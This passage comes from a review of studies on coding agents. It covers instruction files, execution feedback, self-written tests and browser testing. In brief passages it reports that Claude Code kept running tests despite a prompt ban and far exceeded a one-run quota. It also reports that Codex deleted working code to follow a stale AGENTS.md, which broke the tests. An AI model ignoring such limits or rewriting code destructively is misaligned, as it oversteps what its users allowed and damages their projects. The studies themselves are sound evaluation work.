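The new tasks' detailed descriptions may have left the instruction files less to add. Many of the original pull requests had thin descriptions or no tests, so the researchers had GPT-5.2 write a detailed task description and hidden tests for each one, based on the merged change. Developers' real requests are often vaguer, which leaves the agent more to find out. When the researchers rewrote the SWE-bench descriptions in the same way, GPT-5.2's and Qwen3's success rates rose by about 15 points. Model-written files changed these two models' scores by −2 and +2 points with the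 original descriptions, and by −4 and −2 points with the detailed ones. The shift is in the expected direction but small enough to be chance.

### What an agent can find without the file

Much of what people put in instruction files is already in the repository. Gloaguen and colleagues found that the files did not help any agent find the right place in the code meaningfully sooner, although eight of the 12 developer-written files contain an overview of the codebase. They measured this by counting the steps each agent took before it first touched a file that the human fix had changed. GPT-5.1 mini took more steps with an instruction file, because it ran several commands to find the file and then read it, sometimes more than once, even though the harness had already put the text in its context window.

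The researchers then deleted all the other documentation: the README and every similar text file, the example code and the `docs` directory. They left Claude Code out of this test to save money. Without that documentation, the agents did 2.7% better on average with a model-written file than with no file, and better than with the developers' file. So the model-written files contain useful information, but in a documented project they mostly repeat what the documentation already says. A team with an undocumented codebase has more to gain from generating one.

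In *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, Arman and Molybog (2026) gave Gemini 3.5 Flash 11 tasks in which it had to write a corrected version of a source file that it couldn't see. Its answers passed 8% of the tests on average with only the problem report, and 71% with a thorough description of the file. The benefit disappeared when an agent could read the code. Of 58 tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 33 from the problem report alone and 29 when it also had a description of about 80 words. Longer descriptions may do harm. Of 15 tasks from the Django project, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved nine without a description and four with a full-length one. Arman and Molybog think that a complete description makes the agent more likely to rewrite a file that needs only a small edit.

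Their results were very different when the description contained information missing from the code. Arman and Molybog wrote a small program that uses a list of rules to control who may open what. The code applies the first matching rule in the list. The intended behaviour, given only in the description, is that rules have priorities and a "deny" beats an "allow" of the same priority. They asked a weak model to add a function that follows the intended behaviour. It failed in all three attempts without the description and succeeded in all three with it. Two similar programs gave the same result.

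They also tried documentation from OpenWiki, a tool that reads code and writes documentation for coding agents. The model failed all four attempts with it. OpenWiki had correctly described the program as applying the rules in order and ignoring priority, but a tool that reads only the code can't detect that the developers intended something else. The same limit applies to the setup commands that write a first CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, and it helps explain why the developers' files did better than the generated ones.

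Three purpose-built programs show that such knowledge can determine whether a task succeeds, but they don't show how often this happens. Examples from the online shop's file are the limit of 50 calls a day and the warehouse's spelling of "address" as `adress`.

### Whether agents use what the file supplies

The third premise has the best support. The agents in the ETH Zurich experiment used `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the instruction file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it didn't. For tools specific to one repository, the figures were 2.5 and less than 0.05. Poor compliance therefore can't explain why success rates stayed flat.

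Agents will follow an instruction file even when all the surrounding code does something different. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, gave agents a small web application in which every existing function wrote, for example, an identifier as a number (`1`), and asked them to add another function. Without further guidance, none of 60 runs departed from the existing style. When CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md included an instruction to use text (`"1"`) and to give this priority over the existing code, all 60 did. In four open-source projects, a similar rule about response format raised the number of runs that both followed it and passed the functional tests from 0 of 120 to 117 of 120.

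A code example in the task description worked in 38 of 60 runs, while a written rule in the same place worked in 59. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored the example in all 15 runs on identifiers. The example shows one way to write the code, but the agent also has six existing functions that show another, and a rule specifies which to follow.

The functional tests in these experiments accepted both styles, so an ordinary benchmark would have recorded almost no difference between runs with and without the rule, even though the file completely changed the code. This is a serious limitation of using pass rates to evaluate instruction files. Hidden tests don't measure whether a file stops the agent from adding an unapproved library or "correcting" the spelling of `adress`. A team may therefore have good reason to keep a file that doesn't change its agent's pass rate.

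### Why the tasks fail

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, looked at what was missing when agents failed. The tasks came from merged pull requests in three Python projects: a package manager (pdm), a library for Google's Firebase cloud services, and a compiler (opshin). Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted 17, three times in each of three conditions, and the pass rates cover all 288 runs. In the first condition, the agent had no instruction file. In the second, the harness put the full text of AGENTS.md into the prompt. In the third, the agent could open files on separate topics and was given a short hint that they existed.

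| Condition | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| No file | 53.3% (24 of 45) | 58.8% (30 of 51) |
| Full AGENTS.md | 55.6% (25 of 45) | 56.9% (29 of 51) |
| Topic files on demand | 55.6% (25 of 45) | 52.9% (27 of 51) |

The largest difference is three runs. Khatri then examined the near-misses, failures in which only one to four hidden tests failed, because one more piece of information might have rescued these:

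- For the compiler, an agent wrote an entire optimisation step but left a bug in it.
- Another compiler task required the program to reject certain inputs under an older version of a format. The agent had learned the rule for the newer version from the code, then connected the check wrongly.
- A third compiler task needed careful reasoning about which types a variable can have after a series of checks.
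- For the Firebase library, the program had to renew a login token before it expired. The agent's version waited for a request to fail and then tried again.

Khatri concludes that the agents lacked skill, not knowledge. This is convincing for the first three cases. The Firebase case is less clear, since a line such as "renew tokens before they expire" would have told the agent what to do. The project's AGENTS.md, which Khatri rated excellent, had no such line, and its developers could hardly have guessed that this task would come up. That failure counts against the second premise at least as much as the fourth, because a file written in advance will contain only some of the facts that later tasks need.

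As a further check, Khatri reran the Firebase task and one of the compiler tasks, for a total of 36 runs. AGENTS.md did not turn failure into success on either task for either agent. Claude Code passed the Firebase task in two of three runs without an instruction file, one of three with AGENTS.md and none of three with the topic files, but three runs per condition are far too few to show that the files did harm.

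Four near-misses classified by one person are weak evidence for a general claim about why agents fail, but studies of other kinds of written guidance are consistent with it. *SWE-Bench 5G* (2026) covers bugs in the software that runs 5G phone networks. Four models diagnosed more than 91% of the bugs but fixed only 10–30%. Giving the models excerpts from the official 5G standard raised the fix rate for bugs that depended on the standard, but made little difference when the code merely lacked a routine safety check.

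*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and Song, 2026) tested 98 skills (instructions for one kind of task). With them, the average pass rate rose from 76.6% to 76.9%, and 92 of the skills had no statistically significant effect. The few that helped raised the pass rate by up to 17.7 points and contained procedures the agent would otherwise have left out. The harmful ones lowered it by up to 17.0 points, because the agent copied a template from the skill even where the task required something else.

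### How large an effect the studies could have missed

Khatri's results don't rule out a useful effect. If AGENTS.md turned one of the 17 Codex tasks from a certain failure into a certain success, the pass rate would rise by 5.9 points. A gain of 10 points is therefore less than two tasks' worth, and an unlucky run or two on other tasks could hide it. Most of the tasks couldn't show an effect anyway, because the agent either always solved them or never did.

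In Khatri's simulations, an experiment with 17 tasks and three repeats detected even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time. Detecting a 10-point effect 80% of the time would take about 120 to 200 tasks. Repeating the same tasks more often helps less, but going from three repeats to ten still raises the chance of detecting a 15-point effect from 13% to 58%. Khatri also calculates that the effect is below 10 points for Claude Code and below 15 for Codex, but describes these limits as a summary of the sample and does not claim the experiment was large enough to establish them.

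The ETH Zurich experiment, with 138 tasks and four models, comes much closer to the required size. Its p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 4 points around the 2.4-point gain from developers' files. The true effect could therefore be anywhere from slightly negative to a gain of about 6 points, which would be worthwhile for a file that averages 641 words. All four models date from 2025, and the files may help newer models less because they explore better, or more because they follow the files better.

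*Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports clear gains from instruction files. Zhang and colleagues first ran Claude Code with Opus 4.6 three times on each task in SWE-bench Verified. They kept 58 tasks that it had solved once or twice, since these had the most room to change in either direction. The agent then solved 50.0% of these tasks without rules and 56.9% to 63.8% with rules, depending on which of seven collections it was given. Randomly chosen rule files from GitHub did as well as a hand-picked set, and rules for the wrong field, such as advice on the web library React for Python tasks, did slightly better than matching ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that simply having instructions makes the agent work more carefully.

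A simpler explanation is that the run without rules was unlucky. In Zhang and colleagues' second experiment, on the same 58 tasks, the agent solved 60.3% without rules and averaged between 59% and 67% with them, however many it was given. None of the seven collections was individually significantly better than no rules. The statistical evidence for a benefit is that all seven scored higher, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time if the comparisons were independent and each could equally have gone either way. But all seven were compared with the same run without rules, so one low score there would make every collection look good. The experiments also left out project-specific rules, which were 65% of those collected, so the result is little evidence on whether files help by supplying missing knowledge.

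*Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents* (2026) found that general rules did not raise the success rate. Its agent passed 50.2% of tasks with no rules and 49.8% with a public set of rules. With the public rules, it also wrote longer code at a higher cost.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that teams measure their instruction files and maintain them like configuration. Few teams can run 120 tasks to see whether their pass rate changes. They can more easily test one line at a time, by repeating a task on which the agent used to make the mistake that the line is meant to prevent, several times with the line and several times without it. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, 15 runs per condition were plenty, because the result appeared in none of the runs without the rule and all of the runs with it.

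### Why cost rises in one study and falls in another

In the ETH Zurich experiment, model-written files raised the average cost of a task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new tasks. Developers' files raised it by about 19%, ranging from 6% for GPT-5.1 mini to 42% for GPT-5.2. Much of the increase came from agents following the files' instructions. With a file, they ran more tests, searched more and read more files. GPT-5.2 also produced 14–22% more reasoning tokens, the text a model writes while working out what to do. When the researchers removed the section on testing from GPT-5.2's generated files, the cost fell by 16% on SWE-bench Lite and 21% on the new tasks, with no detectable change in the pass rate.

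Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, found instead that Codex finished faster and produced fewer output tokens with an instruction file. They ran Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex on 124 pull requests from 10 repositories, with and without the AGENTS.md that each project had at the time. With the file, the median running time fell from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds (28.64%), and median output tokens fell from 2,925 to 2,440 (16.58%).

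The study did not measure whether the code was correct. It checked 50 of the tasks to confirm that the agent had made a serious attempt, which rules out empty answers but not wrong ones. An agent that tests less also finishes sooner, so part of the saving could reflect lower-quality work.

The two studies also measured different things, with Gloaguen and colleagues reporting cost in dollars and Lulla and colleagues reporting time and tokens. An agent's input is far larger than its output because the harness resends the history at every step, and the median input in Lulla's runs rose by 3.4%. The cost of those runs may therefore have fallen much less than their running time. The studies still partly disagree, because output fell in Lulla's runs while reasoning, which is part of the output, rose in Gloaguen's.

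Task size may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results. Lulla and colleagues limited their tasks to changes of at most 100 lines in five files. The changes behind the ETH Zurich tasks averaged 119 lines, and the largest had 1,973. In a 70-second job, finding the right file takes a large share of the time, so a good overview of the repository could save much of it. On a larger job, the agent has more chances to follow instructions about testing. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the ETH Zurich agents did not find the right files any faster when they had an overview.

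The files also differed. Lulla and colleagues kept only those that described the project and covered its architecture and conventions, while the developer-written files in the other experiment included one of just 24 words.

The choice of agent explains less of the disagreement between the earlier studies than it might seem to. Khatri suggests that they disagree partly because one used Codex and the other used Claude, but Gloaguen and colleagues also ran Codex, with GPT-5.2, and saw one of their largest cost increases with it.

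A file's specific instructions probably matter more than any of these differences. The AGENTS.md of opshin, the compiler in Khatri's study, warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per session without the file, 2.44 times with it, and 1.67 times with the topic files. The average session took 2,689 seconds without the file, 2,066 with it, and 2,032 with the topic files. On the Firebase library, whose tests are fast, sessions got longer with the file, and Codex took about the same time in every condition. Khatri noticed the effect afterwards and has only five opshin tasks to support it, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The mechanism is still plausible, since an instruction to run tests gives the agent more work and a warning about a slow test suite gives it less. An experiment that compares "file" with "no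 file" measures the combined effect of many such lines, so its result depends on which lines the files contain.

### Facts that the model can't know

The argument for instruction files is strongest when a task depends on something newer than the model's training data. In January 2026 the company Vercel tested this with Next.js, the web framework it develops. Version 16 introduced functions that the models had never seen, and without help agents wrote incorrect code or fell back on older methods. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* compares four setups:

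| Setup | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| No documentation | 53% |
| Documentation as a skill | 53% |
| The same skill, with a line in AGENTS.md telling the agent to use it | 79% |
| An index of the documentation in AGENTS.md | 100% |

The skill failed because the agent often didn't use it. The agent could have opened it at any time, but in 56% of cases it never did. The extra line in AGENTS.md raised the rate of use to over 95%, though the wording mattered. When the line said that the agent "must" use the skill, the agent read the documentation first and, in one task, wrote the right page but missed a necessary change to the project's settings. When told to explore the project first and then use the skill, it got both the page and the settings right.

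The index, an 8-kilobyte list of the documentation files and their locations, did better still. It includes an instruction to prefer looking things up to relying on training. The list is in the context window from the start, so the agent only has to open the right file.

Vercel ran this test itself and offers a command that installs the index. It chose functions missing from the training data because documentation matters most for those, so the 47-point gain is weak evidence about everyday tasks. Vercel doesn't state the number of tasks, but every published pass rate is a whole number of nineteenths, which suggests 19 tasks or a multiple of 19. Even with 19, nine failures became successes and no success became a failure, which is unlikely to be luck. The test can't separate the effect of the file from that of the documentation it indexes, because the agent in the first row had no documentation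 at all. An agent that could search the web might have closed some of the gap without either.

An agent that follows an instruction file over its own training will also follow one that is wrong. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports tests on 40 projects whose AGENTS.md no longer matched the code. Only about 4% of the agents' choices agreed with the existing code. In 20 of 80 runs, Codex rewrote working code to match the outdated file, removing a median of 198 lines, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs. Adding a one-sentence instruction to follow the code in case of conflict raised agreement to 91.4% and stopped the rewriting.

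That sentence would be wrong for a project like the one Zhu and colleagues set up, where the team wants new code to depart from the old. The file has to make clear whether a rule describes the present code or is meant to change it. Next.js has since adopted a safer arrangement for facts about outside software. It ships its documentation inside the installed package and adds a short instruction to AGENTS.md for the agent to read it before writing any code. When a team upgrades the framework, the documentation changes with it.

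## Running code and tests while changing existing software

An instruction file gives an agent information before it starts work, while execution feedback is the output the agent gets when it runs a program, such as error messages, test results, logs or printed values. When an agent changes existing software, most of this feedback comes from the compiler or interpreter, the project's own tests, and tests the agent writes. In contests and some experiments, the agent also gets results from a grader that already has the right answers.

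### One bug and four sources of feedback

The online shop accepts returns up to 14 days after delivery. A customer orders a lamp on 26 March, receives it on 29 March and asks to return it on 12 April. The website refuses. A developer tells the agent that the shop turned down a return on day 14, although its terms allow 14 days from delivery. The agent finds this line:

```
return (today - order.ordered_on).days < 14
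```

The line has two faults. It excludes the fourteenth day, and it counts from the order date instead of the delivery date. The agent detects only the first fault.

In its first edit, the agent calls a helper function, `days_between`, without importing it. The Python interpreter stops with the message "name 'days_between' is not defined", which nearly identifies the fix. In many other languages, a compiler would catch this mistake before the program ran. Neither the interpreter nor a compiler can detect that the code counts from the wrong day, because that code is valid.

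The project already has a test that checks that the shop refuses a return 30 days after delivery. It passes before and after the edit. It would have failed if the agent had removed the time limit. But the bug went undetected because nobody had written a test for day 14.

The agent then writes its own test, which creates an order dated 29 March, requests a return on 12 April and expects the shop to accept. The test fails on the old code and passes on the new code, so the bug appears to be fixed. But the agent has entered the delivery date as the order date because it assumes the two are the same. The test passes because it contains the same misunderstanding as the code. If the agent had printed the number of days for the customer's actual order, it would have got 17 and might have noticed the conflict with "day 14".

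A grader's test with all three dates fails because the new code counts 17 days and rejects the request. How much this helps the agent depends on how much of the result it sees. On SWE-bench it sees none. Being told only that the code is wrong would at least make it keep looking, and seeing the failing dates with the expected answer would point it to the delivery date. Outside benchmarks and programming contests there is rarely a grader, so the shop would learn of the remaining bug when the next customer complains.

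Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution*, describe an agent whose tests had the same gap as its code. The agent had to write a function for the Open Library project that recognises non-book products by words such as "DVD" or "Audio Cassette". Its tests of "DVD", "Audiobook", "paperback" and "Hardcover" all passed. The hidden tests also included "dvd" and "audio cassette", which the function missed because the agent hadn't considered lower case.

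### What has to hold for a run to help

Running code turns a failure into a success only if four things are true:

1. The run exposes the fault.
2. The agent reads the result correctly.
3. The repair works.
4. The agent wouldn't have got the task right anyway.

The benefit of running code can be much smaller when the run has to expose the fault and the agent has to understand the result and repair the code. Suppose an agent solves 65 of 100 tasks without running anything. Running code might expose the fault in 10 of the other 35, and the agent might understand the result in eight of those and repair five. The pass rate then rises by five percentage points, or by less if a confusing test result sometimes leads the agent to break a correct patch.

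Agents sometimes misread test results. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that ran the same test eight times within nine steps, filtering the output differently each time, to diagnose two errors. It then set its own changes aside, ran the test again and found that the environment had caused the errors. Other agents used the wrong program to run a project's tests or kept repeating a test whose result was already clear.

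Whether a repair works depends heavily on the kind of error. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, gave seven models short Python exercises and let them try again up to four times after seeing the error message. On one set of 164 exercises, the models repaired about 77% of the programs that used an undefined name, 66% of those with invalid syntax, and only about 45% of those that ran but gave a wrong answer. The agent's missing import is the kind of error the models repaired most often, and its wrong date is the kind they repaired least often. These rates are close to a best case, because the feedback came from the same tests that decided whether the program was correct.

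A second attempt may succeed without any feedback, so a fair test of repair compares it with starting again. Arimbur made this comparison for four models. Llama 3.3 70B solved 93.3% of the exercises by repairing its code and 90.9% with five independent attempts, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B solved 76.8% by repair and 79.9% with independent attempts. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) tested still smaller models and also gave them placebo feedback. Real feedback was not measurably better than the placebo, and the two smallest models did 6 to 7 points better when they started afresh than when they were shown their failed program. In 2023, Olausson and colleagues had similarly found that GPT-4 benefited from repairing its own code but the weaker GPT-3.5 often didn't.

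### The same agents with and without execution

Short exercises may say little about agents that work in large projects. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, therefore took the first 100 tasks of SWE-bench Lite and the first 100 of SWE-bench Verified and varied only how freely an agent could execute code. They tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, and the open-source agent OpenCode with the much weaker model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. There were four levels of access:

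- No execution: the prompt forbids running tests and project scripts, and the environment lacks the packages that the project needs. The agent can still read, search and edit files, and try out a line of plain Python.
- Quota: the prompt gives the agent a budget of one test run or, in a separate condition, three.
- Cost reminder: the agent may run anything, but the prompt points out that each run has a cost.
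- Unrestricted: the prompt sets no limits.

Each agent attempted every task once per condition, which makes 3,000 runs. The table gives the share of tasks solved.

| Agent and tasks | No execution | Quota of 1 | Quota of 3 | Cost reminder | Unrestricted | Tokens saved with no execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63% | 61% | 62% | 63% | 64% | 56% |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64% | 64% | 65% | 67% | 67% | 62% |
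| Codex, Lite | 74% | 68% | 69% | 71% | 73% | 14% |
| Codex, Verified | 73% | 72% | 73% | 71% | 75% | 1% |
| OpenCode, Lite | 7% | 14% | 7% | 9% | 6% | 26% |
| OpenCode, Verified | 13% | 17% | 11% | 13% | 14% | 68% |

On SWE-bench Lite, Claude Code solved 63% of the tasks without running code and 64% when it could run code. Working without running code cut its token use by 56% and its average time per task from 1,028 seconds to 531. Codex saved far less, because test output made up a smaller part of what it processed.

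Despite the ban, Claude Code still tried to run tests about 0.8 times per task and got a usable result about 0.4 times. Lin and colleagues therefore repeated the Verified tasks with the test commands blocked in the harness, and Claude Code solved 63%, against 67% with unrestricted access. It obeyed the quotas even less. With a budget of one run, it attempted more than six per task, so those columns show how agents respond to being told about a budget, not how much a single run helps.

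Lin and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between no execution and unrestricted execution, but they could show that the difference was reliably below five percentage points only for Codex on Verified. Pooling the results narrows the range of plausible differences. Across both sets of tasks, Claude Code and Codex solved 21 tasks only with execution and 16 only without it, a gain of 1.25 points over 400 pairs of runs, with a margin of error of roughly three points. A gain of four points is still possible, but a gain of ten is very unlikely on these tasks.

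The benchmark may hide some of the benefit of running code, since an agent that remembers a SWE-bench fix from its training does not need to run code to find it. Lin and colleagues found that Claude Code wrote identical patches with and without execution 24% of the time, and Codex 1% of the time. The models were therefore mostly not reciting fixes word for word, although a model can also remember the idea of a fix and write it differently. As further evidence against memorization, the researchers note that Qwen's training data ends before SWE-bench Verified appeared. But Verified is drawn from older, public bug reports, and Qwen solved so few tasks that a benefit would have been hard to detect.

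### When execution helped and when it did harm

Across all three agents, unrestricted execution turned 29 failures into successes and 24 successes into failures. Each agent ran only once per condition, so some of these changes are probably due to chance.

Lin and colleagues expected execution to help most with complicated bugs but did not find this pattern. On Verified, execution raised Claude Code's success rate from 73% to 79% on the 62 tasks where the human fix changed one place in the code, and from 52% to 60% on the 25 tasks where it changed two or three. On the 13 tasks with four or more, the rate fell from 46% to 23%. They suggest that large fixes need an overall view of the code, which trial and error disrupts. That may be right, but the fall is from six solved tasks to three, and Codex did equally well on these tasks with and without execution.

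OpenCode did best when the prompt allowed it one test run. Lin and colleagues think that unrestricted test output filled its context window, which holds only 65,000 tokens. Their own counts don't fit this explanation well, because OpenCode completed about 12 test runs per Lite task when the prompt allowed one and fewer than 10 when there was no limit.

There is better evidence on why execution changed so little. Claude Code and Codex rarely needed it to find the fault. On the tasks they solved, they edited at least one of the right files more than 95% of the time, with or without execution. *IssueExec* (2026) suggests that existing tests can contribute more when a system is designed around them. Its system traces which code the relevant tests call, and it scored 10 to 13 points lower at locating faults without the tests. The evaluation did not measure whether an agent then fixed the fault.

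After the agents wrote a patch, their test runs seldom exposed what was still wrong. Claude Code tested its patch on 80 of the tasks it failed to solve, and at least one run passed in 65 of them. Codex tested its patch on 52 of its failed tasks, and at least one run passed in all of them. Many of these passing runs probably resemble the test with the wrong date in the online shop. This measure is loose, because it counts a task with one passing run even if other runs failed.

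### Tests that agents write for themselves

In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied the new test files that agents write. They analysed runs of six models on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The models ran in mini-SWE-agent, a harness that gives them little more than a command line and a brief suggestion to test edge cases. The researchers then reran the tasks with four of the models, changing the prompt to either require or forbid a new test file.

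| Model | Tasks with new test files | Tasks solved | Changed instruction | Change in tasks solved | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% | none | | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% | write tests | −5 of 500 | −4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% | write tests | 0 of 500 | +9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% | write no tests | −13 of 500 | −49% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% | none | | |
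| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% | write no tests | −9 of 500 | −33% |

GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file, yet it solved nearly as many tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, which usually wrote one. This shows that a strong model can do well without writing test files, but it doesn't show that writing them is useless, because the two models differ in many other ways.

Comparing a model's solved and unsolved tasks also doesn't show whether testing helps, because hard tasks lead to both more testing and more failures. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote tests on 84.9% of the tasks it solved and 79.7% of those it didn't. DeepSeek had the largest gap, at 92.3% and 82.5%. When agents did write tests, they ran them more often on unsolved tasks, an average of 6.5 times compared with 4.8 on solved ones.

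The experiment that changed the agents' prompts provides better evidence. With the changed prompt, GPT-5.2 wrote tests on 466 tasks where it had written none before, but its total stayed at 359 solved tasks because it gained 27 and lost 27. When Kimi was told not to write tests, it used about half as many input tokens and solved 13 fewer tasks. None of the four changes in tasks solved is statistically significant, but Kimi's result is consistent with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. Chen and colleagues don't claim that the agents work equally well without new tests. The agents could still run the project's existing tests and one-off commands, so the experiment doesn't measure the value of running code in general.

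Many of these test files mostly print values instead of testing them. Across the five models that wrote enough of them to analyse, the files contained 44,196 statements that print a value from the running program and only 8,796 assertions, which check a condition automatically. More than half of the assertions required one exact value, which may well be wrong if the agent has misunderstood the task. A printed value doesn't depend on what the agent expects, but the agent has to notice if it looks wrong. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found that better models wrote fewer and more precise tests on a benchmark that asks for them, so writing more tests isn't a sign of skill.

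### Feedback that contains the right answer

Running code seems much more useful when the feedback includes the correct output. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, Zhang and Kothari (2026) tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on LeetCode, a website of programming puzzles with an automatic judge. They selected the 32 problems the models had failed most often and gave each model up to ten attempts per problem in Python and in Java. After a wrong answer, the model saw the failing input, the expected output and its own output.

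DeepSeek-R1 had solved none of the 32 problems in a single attempt. In a trial with the settings the study adopted, it solved 68.8% of its problems within ten attempts. On another problem, OpenAI's o4-mini started with a program that passed 98.3% of the judge's test cases. The judge reported an input for which the program had answered 122 instead of 118. The model widened the set of possibilities its program compared, failed on one more case, widened the set again and passed every case.

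Across all four models, the type of failure made a large difference:

| Judge's verdict | Failed attempts | Next attempt did better |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler error | 17 | 88% |
| Crash while running | 46 | 61% |
| Wrong answer | 1,184 | 34% |
| Too slow | 230 | 20% |
| Too much memory | 12 | 33% |

The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, improved after 52% to 60% of their wrong answers, and the other two models after 24% to 31%. An attempt counted as an improvement if it passed more test cases than the previous one, even if it didn't pass them all. Programs that were too slow often need a different algorithm, and the judge's feedback didn't indicate which one. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the time limit ten times in a row on one problem.

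Zhang and Kothari didn't test how many problems the models would have solved in ten attempts without feedback. Some improvement was likely even then, because they had picked problems that the models happened to fail. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how much the feedback helped, though it's hard to see how o4-mini would have found its two missing cases so quickly without the judge.

LeetCode and SWE-bench differ in their tasks as well as their feedback. A LeetCode problem specifies exactly what the program must do, and the difficulty is in computing it. When resolving a SWE-bench bug report, part of the difficulty is working out what the project's developers want, and an agent that gets this wrong will usually test for the wrong thing.

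In *TDFlow*, Han, Maddikayala and colleagues (2025) varied the quality of the tests while keeping the kind of task the same. Their workflow uses separate model sessions to write a patch, debug each failing test and try again. On SWE-bench Verified, it solved 68.0% of the tasks when it wrote its own tests for the bug, and 94.3% when it was given the human-written tests that normally stay hidden. Those human-written tests were also used to score it, but reviewers found only three Verified runs in which it had passed the tests without fixing the underlying problem.

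TDFlow also solved 93.3% of the tasks where all the tests it wrote were valid, meaning that they failed before the human fix and passed after it. Han and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is writing valid tests rather than making them pass. This probably overstates the case, since a model that can write a valid test for a bug has already understood the bug and might have fixed it without the test. Still, the results suggest that a developer can help an agent a great deal by giving it one concrete example and the correct result. For the online shop, that would be the lamp's three dates and the word "accept".

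### Working out the expected result before the test

If nobody supplies the right answer, the agent can try to derive it from the bug report before writing a test. This is one of the ideas behind Liu and colleagues' harness, DeskCheck. It is named after desk checking, in which a programmer traces a program by hand with example inputs. DeskCheck makes the model do this while it looks for the fault, after it has written a patch, and again for each requirement in the report. Before writing tests, the model lists varied inputs, including unusual ones, and works out the correct output for each. In the Open Library case, this list included "dvd", the test failed, and the model repaired the function.

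Liu and colleagues added these reasoning steps one at a time on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which requires larger changes than Verified and covers four programming languages. MiniMax-M3 solved 53% of the tasks with none of the steps, 61% with all except the reasoning about expected outputs, and 68% with all of them. Every version wrote and ran tests, so the final seven-point gain comes from thinking about the tests beforehand, not from running more code.

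A difference of seven tasks out of 100 could partly be luck, with no reported reruns of the different versions. The evidence for DeskCheck as a whole is much stronger. On all 731 tasks, it beat the ordinary harness by 10.5 points with MiniMax-M3, 6.3 with GPT-5.6 Luna and 8.3 with Claude Haiku 4.5, and cost at most $0.28 more per task. These differences are far too large to be chance, but they combine the effects of all the steps.

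Tracing code by hand can replace running it when a test is hard to set up. One task required a function to raise an error when a program's main process called it. An agent in the ordinary harness spent 14 steps trying to create the processes for a test, gave up and submitted a faulty patch. DeskCheck's model first wrote the same patch, then traced what would happen in the main process and saw that the patch would not raise the error.

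Liu and colleagues also had three people review the patches for 234 tasks that MiniMax-M3 had failed with both DeskCheck and the ordinary harness. The reviewers judged 94 of the DeskCheck patches and 96 of the others correct. In one case, the hidden tests called helper functions by names that appeared only in the human fix, so a patch with different names couldn't pass any of the 33 tests. In its audit, OpenAI reported similar faults in SWE-bench Verified. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, some of the patches that passed Claude Code's and Codex's own tests but failed the hidden ones may therefore have been correct.

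## Running the application that is being built

A test calls part of a program with inputs chosen in advance and compares the result with an expected value. A customer of the online shop opens a page, clicks a button and waits for a response. An agent can use the shop the same way if its harness provides a browser, and it can also read what customers never see, such as the server's logs and the stored data.

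Suppose the shop's rule for returns is now correct, and the agent adds a "Return this item" button to the order page. One test confirms that the rule accepts a return on day 14. Another sends a return request directly to the server and finds it in the database. A third checks that the order page contains a button with the right label. All three pass, but nothing happens when a customer clicks the button, because the page's script waits for a click on an element named `return-item` and the button is named `return-button` in the page template. The tests miss the fault because each covers one part of the program, and the fault is in the connection between two parts. An automated browser test could also catch it, but only if somebody had thought to write one that clicks this button.

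### From a click to a repair

An agent with a browser could find and fix the fault like this:

1. It starts the shop's server with made-up orders and opens the order page in a browser that it controls through Playwright, a program for automating browsers. The made-up orders matter, because an agent that clicked through the real shop might refund real customers.
2. It requests a snapshot of the page. This is usually the accessibility tree, the structured text that browsers also pass to screen readers:

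```
heading "Order 1042"
text "Lamp, delivered 29 March"
button "Return this item"
```

3. It clicks the button and takes another snapshot. The two are identical, although a confirmation should have appeared.
4. It looks at the browser's record of network requests. The click sent no request, so the fault must be in the page and not in the server.
5. It reads the page's script, corrects the name, restarts the shop and clicks again. The confirmation appears.
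6. It checks that the database contains the new return, since a page can show a confirmation without saving anything.

In *From Runnable Code to Shippable Applications*, Liang, Wan and colleagues (2026) built a testing agent on this pattern. At each step the model receives the accessibility tree, the expected outcome and the history so far, and replies with either the next browser action or a verdict. If the verdict is failure, the coding agent gets a short report of which step failed, what the page showed and which steps had worked.

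The accessibility tree can list a button without showing that another element covers it, which a screenshot would reveal. The tree also contains almost nothing about a game that draws its whole picture in one area of the page. Logs help with faults that neither the tree nor a screenshot shows, such as the miscounted days that led to the lamp's return being refused.

### What OpenAI gave its agent

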